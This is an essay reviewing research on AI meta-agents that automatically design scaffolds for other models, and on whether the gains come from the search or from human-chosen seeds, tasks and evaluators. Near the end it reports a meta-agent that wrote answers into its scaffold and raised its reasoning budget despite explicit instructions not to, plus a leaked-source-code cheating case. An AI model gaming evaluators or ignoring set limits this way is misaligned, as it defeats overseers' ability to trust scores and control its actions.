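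- In parallel sampling, the model makes five independent attempts.
- In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on a summary of the one before.
- In scaffold evolution, a meta-agent revises one scaffold for all the tasks after each round. The system is AHE, one of the four that the RRSI team tested.
- In what Wang and colleagues call harness scaling, the meta-agent revises a separate scaffold for each task.

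AHE ran without the part that looks up existing scaffolds for the benchmark, so any gain had to come from the search. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each revised its own scaffold. The table gives average scores over the three models and two runs.

| Method | No tests available | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
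| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the model had to pick the best of its own five attempts, and the meta-agent never learned which attempts had succeeded. Sampling still gained about four points. Scaffold evolution ended with a slightly lower score than the scaffold it started from, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. Apparently, a meta-agent can damage a working scaffold when it has to guess what went wrong.

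With tests, sampling's 82.0% can't be compared directly with scaffold evolution's 69.7%, because the first score comes from five attempts and the second from one. Sampling's pass@1 equals its pass@5 because the tests choose among the five attempts before scoring. It is fairer to compare 82.0% with the 79.0% that scaffold evolution reaches in five attempts, and the smallest model accounts for all of that difference. With Opus 4.6 the two methods are nearly level (84.8% for sampling and 83.2% for scaffold evolution), and with GPT-5.4 scaffold evolution is ahead (89.3% to 87.1%).

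The main argument of Wang and colleagues still holds after this correction. If the search had produced better scaffolds, single attempts should have improved a lot, but they improved by only two points. Nearly all of the rise to 79.0 comes from having five tries. The comparison also favors the search by leaving out the cost of revising the scaffold.

People can reuse a searched scaffold on new tasks that have no tests, which is a possible advantage over sampling. To check this, the team ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but doubling the budget to ten attempts didn't help either. Opus 4.6 then scored 63.0%, compared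 with 63.3% with the initial scaffold.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and write that most of the edits "memorize fixes". Their examples come mainly from harness scaling, which is supposed to fit one task. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, the meta-agent wrote facts about that dataset into the prompt. In scaffold evolution, it mostly added general advice, such as to produce the required files early and recheck the instructions before finishing, along with code to enforce some of it. That advice isn't tied to any task, so a likelier reason for the flat result is that it was redundant for strong models.

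The team also suggests that a scaffold can do little to improve scores on Terminal-Bench. Models already score high on it, fixing the remaining failures may require better reasoning, and a command line with a basic prompt is enough for most tasks the models can solve.

### Games, where revising the scaffold helped

This explanation predicts that scaffold search should help on tasks that are harder, less familiar and richer in feedback. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, allowing up to 2,000 actions per game. They started from VISTA, a strong human-built scaffold that gives the model images of the game and tools for inspecting them. As a baseline, they used VISTA without its memory and let the model replay and refine its strategy but not change the scaffold.

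| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA without memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA with the memory files its designers built | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus tools, skills and rules that the model writes | 77.5 | 38.2 |

From the first row to the last, both models' scores rose by about 80%. Some of that gain comes only from restoring a human design, since VISTA's designers had decided that the model should keep a guide to the game and a scratchpad. The last step is the model's own work, and it added 18 points for Opus and 12 for Terra.

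One game shows why tools helped. The player must match small symbols, and two symbols count as the same if one is a rotation or mirror image of the other. With memory alone, Terra misjudged the size of the symbols, resorted to trying combinations, and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that reads each symbol's pixels exactly and another that compares symbols in every orientation. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions. Better notes could not have fixed the problem, because the model was taking notes on symbols it had misread.

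The budgets are matched less closely here than on Terminal-Bench, because the limit is on actions in the game, and the version that writes and runs tools may have used the model much more. A second, stricter test used five tasks from EdgeBench, in which the model writes programs that play games such as NetHack. Both methods had 12 hours, including time spent revising the scaffold. Revision raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

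In both tests, the model adapted its scaffold to one game and the team scored it on that same game. The results are good evidence that a model can build what it needs for an unfamiliar task, but not that it can produce a reusable design, which scaffold evolution had failed to do on Terminal-Bench.

### What the searches had designed

Another way to test the rival explanation is to examine what the winning scaffolds do. Jwalapuram and colleagues did this for six automated systems, including Meta Agent Search and AFlow, and compared each with self-consistency over five answers.

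The designs that Meta Agent Search produced were labeled by fixed rules, using a list of known patterns such as voting, merging several answers or adding a verifier. On GPQA's science questions, only designs with a self-consistency pattern stood out. They averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average for all designs. More specialized ways of coordinating agents made almost no difference.

Seven of the 14 final workflows from AFlow searches, which used three models on five sets of tasks, run a single prompt three times and combine the answers. This is self-consistency with fewer samples, and four of the seven scored lower than ordinary self-consistency. The searches also cost far more than self-consistency. With GPT-5 on GPQA, self-consistency scored 87.4% for $46, while AFlow scored 84.1% for $275 and Meta Agent Search scored 85.2% for $832, both including the cost of the search.

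Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that automated searches mostly rediscover self-consistency under more complicated names. But people had already put that method into the searches. Self-consistency is one of the seeds in Meta Agent Search's archive. Jwalapuram's team gave AFlow only three operators, which make a plain model call, make a call that reasons step by step, and combine several answers. The obvious design to build from these is one that asks several times and combines the answers. The original AFlow experiments had a richer set, including operators that run code. The result therefore shows only that these searches seldom get beyond their starting materials, not that automated design always ends in a vote.

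In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by fixing the number of model calls in the search. They used a small frozen model and a simulation of household chores. Evolving the prompt of a single agent raised its success rate on 134 held-out tasks by 9.7 points. Evolving a team of planner, executor and critic gave 1.5 points more, which isn't statistically significant, and the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The evolved prompts for the planner and critic ended up empty.

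### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a searched scaffold raises pass@1, the model may be solving tasks it could not solve before, or it may be succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first case expansion and the second elicitation. They ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the meta-agent, then tested the seed scaffold and the winning scaffold up to 128 times on every task.

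LawBench, where the model reads a description of a case and names the criminal charges, is the clearest example of elicitation. With the small model GPT-OSS-20B, the searched scaffold raised pass@1 from 18.9% to 44.0%. But given 64 attempts per case, the model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once with the seed scaffold and 56 with the searched one. It solved 49 cases with both, and these account for 21 of the 25 points gained in pass@1.

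In the same figures, the small model in its searched scaffold beat the six-times-larger GPT-OSS-120B in the seed scaffold by 16 points with one attempt. But the larger model was ahead from 11 attempts on, which qualifies the common claim that a good scaffold makes a small model as strong as a large one.

This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the searched scaffold. The seed gives the model a new selection of solved examples on each attempt, which makes the attempts more varied and so raises the chance that one succeeds. Also, 64 attempts are useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer among them. A user who gets one answer and can't check it is much better off with a 44% chance of it being right than a 19% chance.

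Searched scaffolds do sometimes expand what a model can solve, mostly where it can look things up or act. On a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the seed scaffold repeated the original question as its second search query, never found the article on the producer, George Litto, and failed all 128 times. The searched scaffold used the name it had just found as its second query, reached the article 125 times, and answered correctly 122 times. On AppWorld's 63 hard tasks, searched scaffolds raised the share that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once in 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, a gain of four to six tasks.

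The gain nearly disappears on HotpotQA's hard questions. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions. The seed scaffold solved 29 of them at least once, and the searched scaffolds solved 29 or 30. A larger model in the seed scaffold solved 32. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions in the practice set. The model became more reliable at solving hard questions in a single attempt, but the number it could solve at least once stayed at 30.

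They also tested the text-classification scaffold on three new sets of texts, with new examples to learn from. In 64 attempts, its solve rate was 6 to 11 points lower than the seed's. One reason is a rule in its code that picks a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. When there are many short labels, the rule picks a prompt that allows several answers at once. That suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but it fails on questions from bank customers, each of which has exactly one correct label. A person reading the rule would probably have seen the problem, but the search's feedback could not reveal it.

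### Revisions that fail to help

A useful revision needs a meta-agent that can write it and a worker model that can use it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these abilities separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by pairing different models in the two roles. The meta-agents wrote skills (short guides to a procedure) and, on one of three benchmarks, prompts and memories.

The choice of model to write the revisions made little difference. The average gains produced by the best and worst meta-agents differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest meta-agent, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on one benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by only about one task. In one case the two models wrote skills with the same steps in the same order, and an Opus agent given either skill completed a data-processing task that it had got partly wrong without one.

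Which model used the revisions mattered much more. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Worker model | Score with initial scaffold | Best gain from revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 |

(The gain is the highest over three meta-agents, which flatters the small ones.)

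The strongest models have less room to improve, while the weakest has plenty of room but often can't use the help. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25% of its runs, sometimes because it put the request in the wrong format. When it opened one, it followed the guidance 14% of the time. Opus 4.6 opened a skill in 96% of its runs and followed the guidance 76% of the time.

Lin and colleagues recommend spending money on the worker model and saving it on the meta-agent. That advice probably holds only for written guidance. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, let meta-agents rewrite the whole scaffold, and there the choice of meta-agent made a big difference. They tested five models on four sets of tasks and measured how much of the possible improvement each achieved:

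$$g = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{seed}}}{1 - s_{\text{seed}}}$$

where each $s$ is a share of held-out tasks solved, so $g$ is 0 for no improvement and 1 for a perfect score. On OfficeQA, which tests question answering from public documents, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.63 in its better setup and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.14. On BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of documents) and on Terminal-Bench, Terra's gains were too small to tell from zero.

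In most runs, the final scaffold's score on the held-out tasks was lower than the best score during the search. In some runs the meta-agent submitted the seed unchanged, which can be the right decision. No model did this in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment.

Luck can't explain the larger gains, because Ursekar and colleagues measured them on unseen tasks and averaged three attempts at each. Extra model use could still explain part of them. The OfficeQA seed scaffold stops after 24 turns, and the meta-agent changed this limit in 17 of the 20 main runs on that benchmark. The study has no baseline that makes repeated attempts with the seed scaffold using the same amount of model use.

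### If the search adds little, did people add much?

The reply that models can now design scaffolds works only where a model's design beats extra attempts, which isn't the case on Terminal-Bench with strong models. But the objection that people supplied the intelligence also works only where the scaffold matters. If Opus 4.6 does as well with a single command-running tool as with anything a meta-agent adds, an engineer's elaborate scaffold may also add little, and human design would then explain little of the score. The objection is also weaker where a scaffold elicits ability the model already had, as on the LawBench cases that the model could sometimes solve before a person or machine improved the scaffold.

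A failed search doesn't prove this, however, because an engineer may succeed where a search fails. Ursekar and colleagues ran five ready-made, human-designed scaffolds on the same held-out tasks with the same worker models. The last column below converts the best average gain on each benchmark back into a score.

| Tasks | Seed | Human-designed scaffolds | Best searched scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
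| OfficeQA | 34% | 51–73% | 76% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 43–70% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 33–61% | 46% |
| GAIA (multi-step assistant tasks) | 0% | 17–51% | 49% |

The searched scaffolds roughly match the best human ones on three of the four benchmarks, although they had practice tasks from each benchmark and the ready-made scaffolds did not. On Terminal-Bench, an engineer's scaffold scored more than twice as high as the seed and well above the searched scaffolds. So scores on this benchmark can be quite sensitive to the scaffold, at least with a weak seed and Grok Build as the worker model. The suggestion that a command line and a basic prompt are enough may be true only of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

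The objection gets its strongest support from puzzles that Jwalapuram and colleagues made. In each puzzle, the solver is given a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and must work out which investor could first have reached a certain profit. GPT-5 with self-consistency solved 57.0%. The best of the six automated systems solved about 63%, and AFlow solved 56.9%. Meta Agent Search, which was limited to ten rounds to save money, solved 20.2%. A scaffold that the researchers designed by hand solved 96.5% and cost only 16% more than self-consistency.

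Repeated attempts can't explain a lead of almost 40 points, and the search systems did not find the design. The researchers had an advantage because they had built the puzzles to split into separate steps and then wrote a scaffold that splits them that way. In that scaffold, one model call works out the structure of the question, others find the trades and do the sums for each investor, and an ordinary program compares the results. People did the difficult part of the job here, but the scaffold still needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it scored 22.6%, against 22.1% for self-consistency. The team did not try a coding agent that can read full records of its failures, as Meta-Harness does, so newer searches may do better on these puzzles.

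## What people supply in each case

The table compares the seven main cases. The last column lists what people have to prepare before the same system can take on a different kind of task.

| Case | Seed | Editable parts | Instructions | Evaluator | Selection rule | New human work for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, 2024 | Five to seven published designs | One Python function | Invent "interestingly new" agents | Benchmark answers; returns a score | Keep every agent that runs | Task description, scoring; for ARC, also tools |
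| AFlow, 2024 | One plain model call, plus ready-made operators | Prompts and connecting code | Make one change; names known techniques | Benchmark answers; returns mistakes with the right answers | Random draw favoring high scores | Operators, scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Coding agent with two tools | The agent's own code | Long prompt for diagnosing coding failures | Software tests, which the diagnosing model can read | Random draw favoring high scores and few offspring | Outside coding, a new diagnosis prompt |
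| Hyperagents, 2026 | One plain model call, plus a simple meta-agent | Both, including the meta-agent's instructions | One line | Past human decisions, a simulator or software tests | Same kind of draw | Data, scoring |
| Meta-Harness, 2026 | Strong human-made scaffolds | Whole scaffold | Short guide to each domain | Scores and full run records | None for parents; best scores win | Guide, seeds, practice tasks, scoring |
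| Self-Harness, 2026 | Minimal agent with slots for advice | One file containing the slots | Small edits, each for one kind of failure | Benchmark tests, with failures sorted by cause | Gain on one task set, no loss on the other | Minimal seed, practice tasks, scoring |
| ARC-AGI-3 study, 2026 | Documentation but no design | Whole scaffold | Score high, spend little | Game scores and full records | Latest revision always replaces the last | None for another game; otherwise documentation, scoring |

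El and colleagues summarize this kind of search in ten lines of pseudocode. Its inputs are a set of training examples, a library of starting agents, and a function that scores each candidate. Between 2024 and 2026 the library mostly shrank, from a collection of published designs to none in the ARC-AGI-3 study. The part the meta-agent could edit grew from one function to a whole scaffold, and in Hyperagents it included the meta-agent itself. But in every case people chose the training examples and decided how to score the candidates.

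The trend isn't smooth. AFlow started from a blank workflow in 2024, while Meta-Harness starts from some of the best scaffolds people have written. Hu and colleagues say one advantage of searching in code is that the search can build on existing human work, such as the ready-made search tools in the LangChain library. A team that wants the highest score has no reason to withhold good designs from its meta-agent, so starting from strong scaffolds is only weak evidence that the search needed them.

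The amount of feedback also grew. Lee and colleagues estimate that six earlier methods for improving prompts and code gave the model between 2,000 and 26,000 tokens of information per step, while a single evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce up to 10 million. A critic could argue that the feedback now provides the help that the seed used to provide.

### How to solve a task and what counts as solving it

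People can supply some knowledge of how to fix bugs, as an engineer does by writing a retry loop, or they can only define success, for example by deciding that a repair is good when all the tests pass. The objection that people supplied the intelligence is much stronger in the first case.

AFlow's operators, the function that checks ARC programs in Meta Agent Search, and the human-made scaffold Terminus-KIRA in Meta-Harness all contain knowledge of how to solve a task. So does the library of solved problems in the Meta-Harness math experiment, although it looks like data. Lee and colleagues thought that looking up solved problems might help with olympiad math, so they collected problems from eight datasets and removed any that matched the test problems. The search then produced a scaffold that sorts each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and picks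 examples from the library differently for each. For geometry, it shows one hard reference problem and the two closest matches. The model designed this way of choosing examples, but the idea of looking up solutions came from people.

In Hyperagents and the ARC-AGI-3 study, people mostly supplied the task and not the method. For paper review, they supplied papers and conferences' decisions on them. For the games, they supplied a description of the interface and the scoring. Neither contains a method. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is in between, because its seed came with a test runner and a description that named two missing features.

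A critic can reply that choosing the tasks also takes know-how. Lee and colleagues advise people to pick practice tasks that the starting scaffold finds hard, since otherwise the search has little to improve. In the Self-Harness experiments, Zhang and colleagues used only 64 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. They dropped tasks that relied on unstable websites or that required the agent to handle images or other media, which the starting scaffold didn't support. The team wanted to measure the effect of its edits, not of a missing feature. That makes sense for an experiment, but an engineer improving a scaffold might well add support for images, and the choice of tasks meant the search never had to do so.

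### Help for one task and help for many

Some help is useful for only one kind of task, including most of AFlow's operators and Meta-Harness's guides and library of math problems. Other help is more general. The one-line instruction in Hyperagents is the same in every domain, and the coding tool in the ARC-AGI-3 study contains nothing about games. Self-Harness has both kinds. Its slots for advice would suit almost any agent, but the team wrote a separate minimal seed for each benchmark.

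It can be hard to tell from the wording of a piece of help how general it is. DGM prompts o1, the model that diagnoses failures, for improvements that would be useful in any code repository, but the prompt also presents every failure as a GitHub issue with a patch and a set of tests. Outside programming, DGM scored zero in the median run.

For the Hyperagents comparison, Zhang and colleagues rewrote this prompt by hand. They replaced the issue, the patch and the tests with two slots, one for information about the task and one for a report of the results. They also told o1 that it could improve the agent doing the task as well as the agent editing the code. DGM did far better outside programming with this version. The rewrite made the prompt more general. Zhang and colleagues describe it as customizing DGM for each domain, but the published prompt mentions neither papers nor robots. So DGM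 needed fairly little human work to do well outside coding, at least once someone had noticed what was wrong.

A critic can point out that general ideas may take more intelligence than specialized ones. Whoever first thought of self-consistency has improved many systems and deserves credit for all of them. But general help can't explain why one system does well at a particular task while others with the same help do badly. The ARC Prize Foundation's version of the objection also doesn't cover general help, since it concerns help specific to one task.

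### Work done once and work repeated

Work done once can serve several systems. The DGM team wrote its rule for drawing parents in 2025, and Hyperagents and a later system for designing algorithms adopted it. In DGM, an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises most steeply around a score of 50%, whatever the task. Hyperagents changed only that point, setting it to the average score of the three best agents so far, so the rule also works on tasks where no agent gets near 50%. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) later offered a general framework for such systems, with checks against overfitting and a list of warning signs.

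People have to repeat other work for every task. Meta-Harness needs a new guide for each domain, and AFlow needs new operators. All seven systems need practice tasks and a way to score them, and reuse has not removed that need.

An engineer who builds a scaffold by hand also needs practice tasks and scoring to know whether it works. When an AI search designs the scaffold instead, people still supply the tasks and scoring but no longer do the design work, so they do contribute less.

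The time saved may be less than it seems, though, because a search relies more heavily on its evaluator than an engineer does. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the practice set small enough for about 50 full evaluations per search. With their own sets of 50 to 100 tasks, that comes to 2,500 to 5,000 scored attempts. A program has to judge all of these without supervision, while an engineer can read ten outputs and notice a problem. Nobody knows how much of the saved time goes back into the evaluator, because published costs usually leave out labor. For example, the costs that Lehmann and Vahdati report for their ARC-AGI-3 study cover only model use, although the work took at least five weeks.

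### What an evaluator gives away

The evaluator is the critics' best evidence that the human contribution moved rather than disappeared. In the earlier example, an engineer has collected fifty calendar bugs and is searching for a scaffold that repairs them. If the evaluator returns only that 19 of the 50 repairs passed, the meta-agent gets little information beyond the fact that the scaffold is mediocre.

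Suppose the evaluator also returns the output of every failed test. For the leap-day bug, the output shows that a yearly event created on 29 February 2024 should fall on 28 February in 2025, and that the function "add_year" crashed instead. This identifies the faulty function, an input that triggers the crash, and the expected date in a year without a 29 February. Whoever wrote the test chose that date, and 1 March would have been just as defensible. The meta-agent can copy the choice into the scaffold's instructions, which will raise the practice score, but part of the solution then came from the test's writer.

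The real searches vary a lot in how much they reveal this way. DGM gives o1 the hidden tests and their results, but instructs it to look for general improvements. AFlow gives its meta-agent the right answers to questions that the workflow got wrong. In both cases, people wrote these tests and answers long before the search, often for another purpose. The tests in SWE-bench, for instance, come from the software projects' own maintainers.

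But the 10 million tokens of feedback overstate what people contributed, because most of what Meta-Harness saves is a record of what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and their results. If that record shows that an agent submitted a repair without running any tests, it suggests an obvious improvement to the scaffold, and no person had to understand the problem first.

An evaluator also influences a scaffold through what it rewards. In the Self-Harness experiments, MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file as early as possible and improve it later. This is good advice on Terminal-Bench, where a run that ends without the file fails. On AppWorld, which checks the state of several apps, the surviving edits dealt with retrieving all the relevant data and properly marking tasks as complete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality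 of the evaluator and that some edits may only suit the benchmark. They add that higher-stakes changes would need a stricter test than not lowering the pass rate.

Some evaluators, at the other extreme, give almost no information about the solution. In the Hyperagents robot task, the score is the height of the torso, and jumping earns more than standing tall. The robot has to crouch before it can jump, so a good reward must allow the score to drop briefly. The evolved agents nearly always found such rewards, though the score gave no hint of this. Claude's training data probably included text about jumping robots, but the people who set up the search did not tell it about jumping.

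ARC-AGI-3's games are also close to this extreme. In the game FT09, clicking a tile changes its color, and small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbors must match a reference color. No text explains these rules. The game does show the player's progress through the levels, and later levels introduce controls that change several tiles at once, after the player has used ones that change a single tile. A designer chose that order, which helps teach the game. Human players get the same help, so it gives the model no special advantage.

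Even when people supply only a score, they have to guard against cheating. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Kepler, a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 that scored 100 on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. Kepler's author also reported an earlier perfect run that was invalid because source code had leaked. Lehmann and Vahdati kept the live games out of the coding sessions, cut off internet access, and replayed the recorded actions through ARC's official service to confirm the scores. People supply these precautions, which prevent cheating but don't help solve the games.

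Meta-agents will use such gaps if people leave them open. *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents* describes a meta-agent that wrote answers into the scaffold. If a task mentioned a certain summary file, the new code supplied the exact date ranges the file should cover. The meta-agent also raised the model's reasoning budget despite clear instructions not to. A person can spot this by reading the code, but the score alone looks like progress.

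The claim that people's contribution moved into the evaluator is most convincing for programming benchmarks with detailed tests, especially when the meta-agent can read the tests. It is much weaker for the games and the robot, where people defined success and left the method open.

### Where no reliable evaluator exists

Zhang and colleagues focused AFlow on reasoning tasks that a program can score with a number. Many jobs have no such test. For example, no program can determine whether a business plan is sound or an essay is worth reading.

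A common way around this is to collect past human judgments and reward agreement with them. Hyperagents includes paper review because it has no objective right answer, and reviewers with different priorities reach different decisions. It uses real decisions from two machine learning conferences: 100 papers for practice, 100 for choosing among agents and 100 for the final test. It includes the second set because agents that imitate human judges are especially likely to overfit. People contribute more here than the size of the search setup suggests, because each decision took several experts hours of reading, and the search condenses their judgment into a checklist.

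Using another model as the judge costs less, but someone has to check the judge. If nobody supplies any judgment, a search has no basis for choosing among candidates. In the Terminal-Bench experiment where the meta-agent never learned which attempts had succeeded, the revised scaffolds ended up performing slightly worse than the original. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

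The reply that models can design their own scaffolds currently works best in fields where success is easy to check. In other fields, an engineer can still improve a scaffold by reading its output and using judgment. A model could presumably do some of that too, but the seven cases provide little evidence either way because they all used a score.

### What engineers still do

Commercial scaffolds differ from research prototypes. The June 2026 paper Self-Harness states that scaffolds for agents, including products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, "have largely been engineered by human experts". Lee and colleagues had similarly written in March that practitioners inspect failures, adjust their rules of thumb, and try a small number of designs.

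"Engineered by people" no longer implies that people wrote the code. Leading coding agents already write parts of their own scaffolds, and models now help build the search setups too. Lehmann and Vahdati say that language models helped them program their experiment and review its code. The two researchers came up with the idea, chose the protocol and the data, and verified the results. This complicates the claim that a search setup embodies its designers' intelligence, because a model may have written a good part of the setup.

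Working programmers seem to be dividing the labor in a similar way. *Fragments* (2026), a set of notes on Martin Fowler's website, reports on a retreat for software developers in July. The retreat had a session on "harness engineering", a term nobody had heard of at the first such retreat early in the year. The participants talked about guides, which steer an agent before it acts, and sensors, which check what it has done. Most of the discussion of guides was about keeping the model's attention on the right material, since models don't use all of a long text equally well. One participant keeps the agent's instruction file under 200 lines. The participants were also paying more attention to sensors that run as ordinary programs. People who write sensors are building evaluators, while those who write guides are often still supplying knowledge of how to do the job.

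Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI safety researcher who has since cofounded another AI company, expects part of this work to last. She reviewed 35 papers on scaffolds and self-improvement in a July 2026 blog post. According to NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*, she thinks models will eventually absorb many improvements now in the scaffold, but that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear". Specifying goals means saying what counts as success. Context is harder to classify because it can include both facts and advice. For example, a note that a company's calendar starts the week on Sunday gives a fact that no model could guess, while a note to check the date functions first is advice on how to find the bug.

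McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, goes further and predicts that the scaffold will come to serve people's attention instead of the model's. As models take over what scaffolds do for them now, the remaining software would mainly present an agent's work to the person responsible for it. Models have not taken over everything yet, since general memory still makes a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. If the prediction comes true, engineers will spend their time deciding what they want and judging whether they got it, and the scaffold will contain little human know-how for critics to point to.

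## Whether a search can return more than its designers put in

In all seven cases people chose the tasks and the scoring, and critics can argue about how much of the answer each choice supplied. Their most general objection doesn't depend on those details. It is that people's setup already implied whatever the search would find, so a model that writes its own scaffold only recovers what its designers put in. Two mathematical results about search seem to support this.

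### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search methods on every possible problem at once. Let $V$ be a finite set of candidates, such as all scaffolds up to a certain length, and let $S$ be a finite set of possible scores. A problem is then a table $f$ that gives every candidate a score, and there are $|S|^{|V|}$ such tables. A search method tests one candidate at a time. It may use all the earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but it never tests the same one twice. Let $E_k$ be any outcome that depends only on the first $k$ scores, for example that at least one of them is above 90%. Then for any two methods $A$ and $B$,

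$$\frac{1}{|S|^{|V|}}\sum_{f} P(E_k \mid f, A) \;=\; \frac{1}{|S|^{|V|}}\sum_{f} P(E_k \mid f, B)$$

Averaged over all possible tables, every method is equally likely to succeed within $k$ tests. For example, three scaffolds that each pass or fail have eight possible tables. Any two of the scaffolds both fail in exactly two of these tables, so a search that tests two scaffolds finds a passing one in the other six, however it chooses them. On average, a method that always moves toward higher scores does no better than one that always moves toward lower scores.

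Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, gives a simpler version in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. If someone spreads a shuffled deck face down on a table, no procedure for turning over cards finds the ace of spades faster than any other, because the cards already turned over give no information about where the ace is among the rest.

A method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than it on others, so success depends on a match between the method and the problem. Wolpert and Macready add that someone has to know the problem's structure and choose the method to suit it, because a helpful structure isn't enough by itself. A critic would say that the designer is the one who does this.

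### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks turned this idea into a measurement. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare the chance $p$ that blind search succeeds with the chance $q$ that the actual search does. They call the difference, on a logarithmic scale, active information:

$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

The measure is in bits, and each bit doubles the chance of success. One of their examples is a five-digit lock that must be opened within eight tries. Knowing that all the digits are even cuts the possible combinations from 100,000 to 3,125, which makes success 32 times as likely and is worth five bits. False information can make the measure negative. If the digits are all odd, someone who tries only even ones will never open the lock.

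For a scaffold, suppose an engineer faces 20 yes-or-no design choices, such as whether to rerun the tests after every edit. That gives $2^{20}$ possible scaffolds, about a million. Suppose also that 16 of the choices have to be right and the other four make no difference. Then $2^4 = 16$ scaffolds are good, and a random pick is good with probability $p = 16/2^{20} = 2^{-16}$, or 1 in 65,536. A search that ends with a good scaffold half the time has $q = 2^{-1}$, so its active information is

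$$\log_2 \frac{2^{-1}}{2^{-16}} = 15 \text{ bits}$$

Dembski and Marks attribute such bits to "the action of the programmer", who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. They also ask researchers to report how hard a problem is for blind search and how much problem-specific information their method contains. This request is sensible whether or not the rest of the argument is right.

### The search for a search

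Designers who lack the necessary knowledge might hope to find a good search method by searching for one. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, argue that this is at least as hard as the original problem. They represent a search method as a list of probabilities, one for each candidate the search might end on, and then pick a list blindly from all possible lists. If there are $K$ candidates and only one is good, the share of lists that find it with probability at least $\hat{q}$ is

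$$(1-\hat{q})^{K-1}$$

With 100 scaffolds, a blind pick finds the good one 1% of the time. By the formula, the chance of blindly picking a list that finds it at least 10% of the time is $0.9^{99}$, or about 1 in 34,000. Blindly finding this mildly better search is therefore much harder than blindly finding the scaffold. In general, the difficulty grows exponentially with the active information wanted.

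The argument applies again one level up, to a search for a search for a search. If it is right, making the meta-agent editable, as Hyperagents does, only moves the question up a level. Dembski and Marks conclude that the lowest-level search will have no active information unless someone or something introduces it at some level.

This work comes from the debate over intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of an intelligent agent's work. Dembski wrote the 2010 paper as a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, which promotes the claim. The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) quotes Marks's website, which describes a chain of information sources leading back to an intelligent designer. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski describes his later monograph as presenting a general law that searches only redistribute existing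 information.

None of this makes the theorems false. Joe Felsenstein, an evolutionary biologist and one of the main critics, accepts them and rejects the conclusion.

### Are all problems equally likely?

Häggström replies that averaging over all possible tables treats every score as if it were drawn separately at random, so similar candidates have unrelated scores. If living things worked that way, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a whole genome at random. Häggström points out that human DNA mutates so often that none of us would then be alive.

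Real problems usually have what Häggström calls clustering, meaning that similar candidates tend to get similar scores. This is at least roughly true of scaffolds. For example, raising the retry limit from five to six rarely makes a good scaffold useless. A search that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help can exploit clustering. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates, and almost none of those have clustering.

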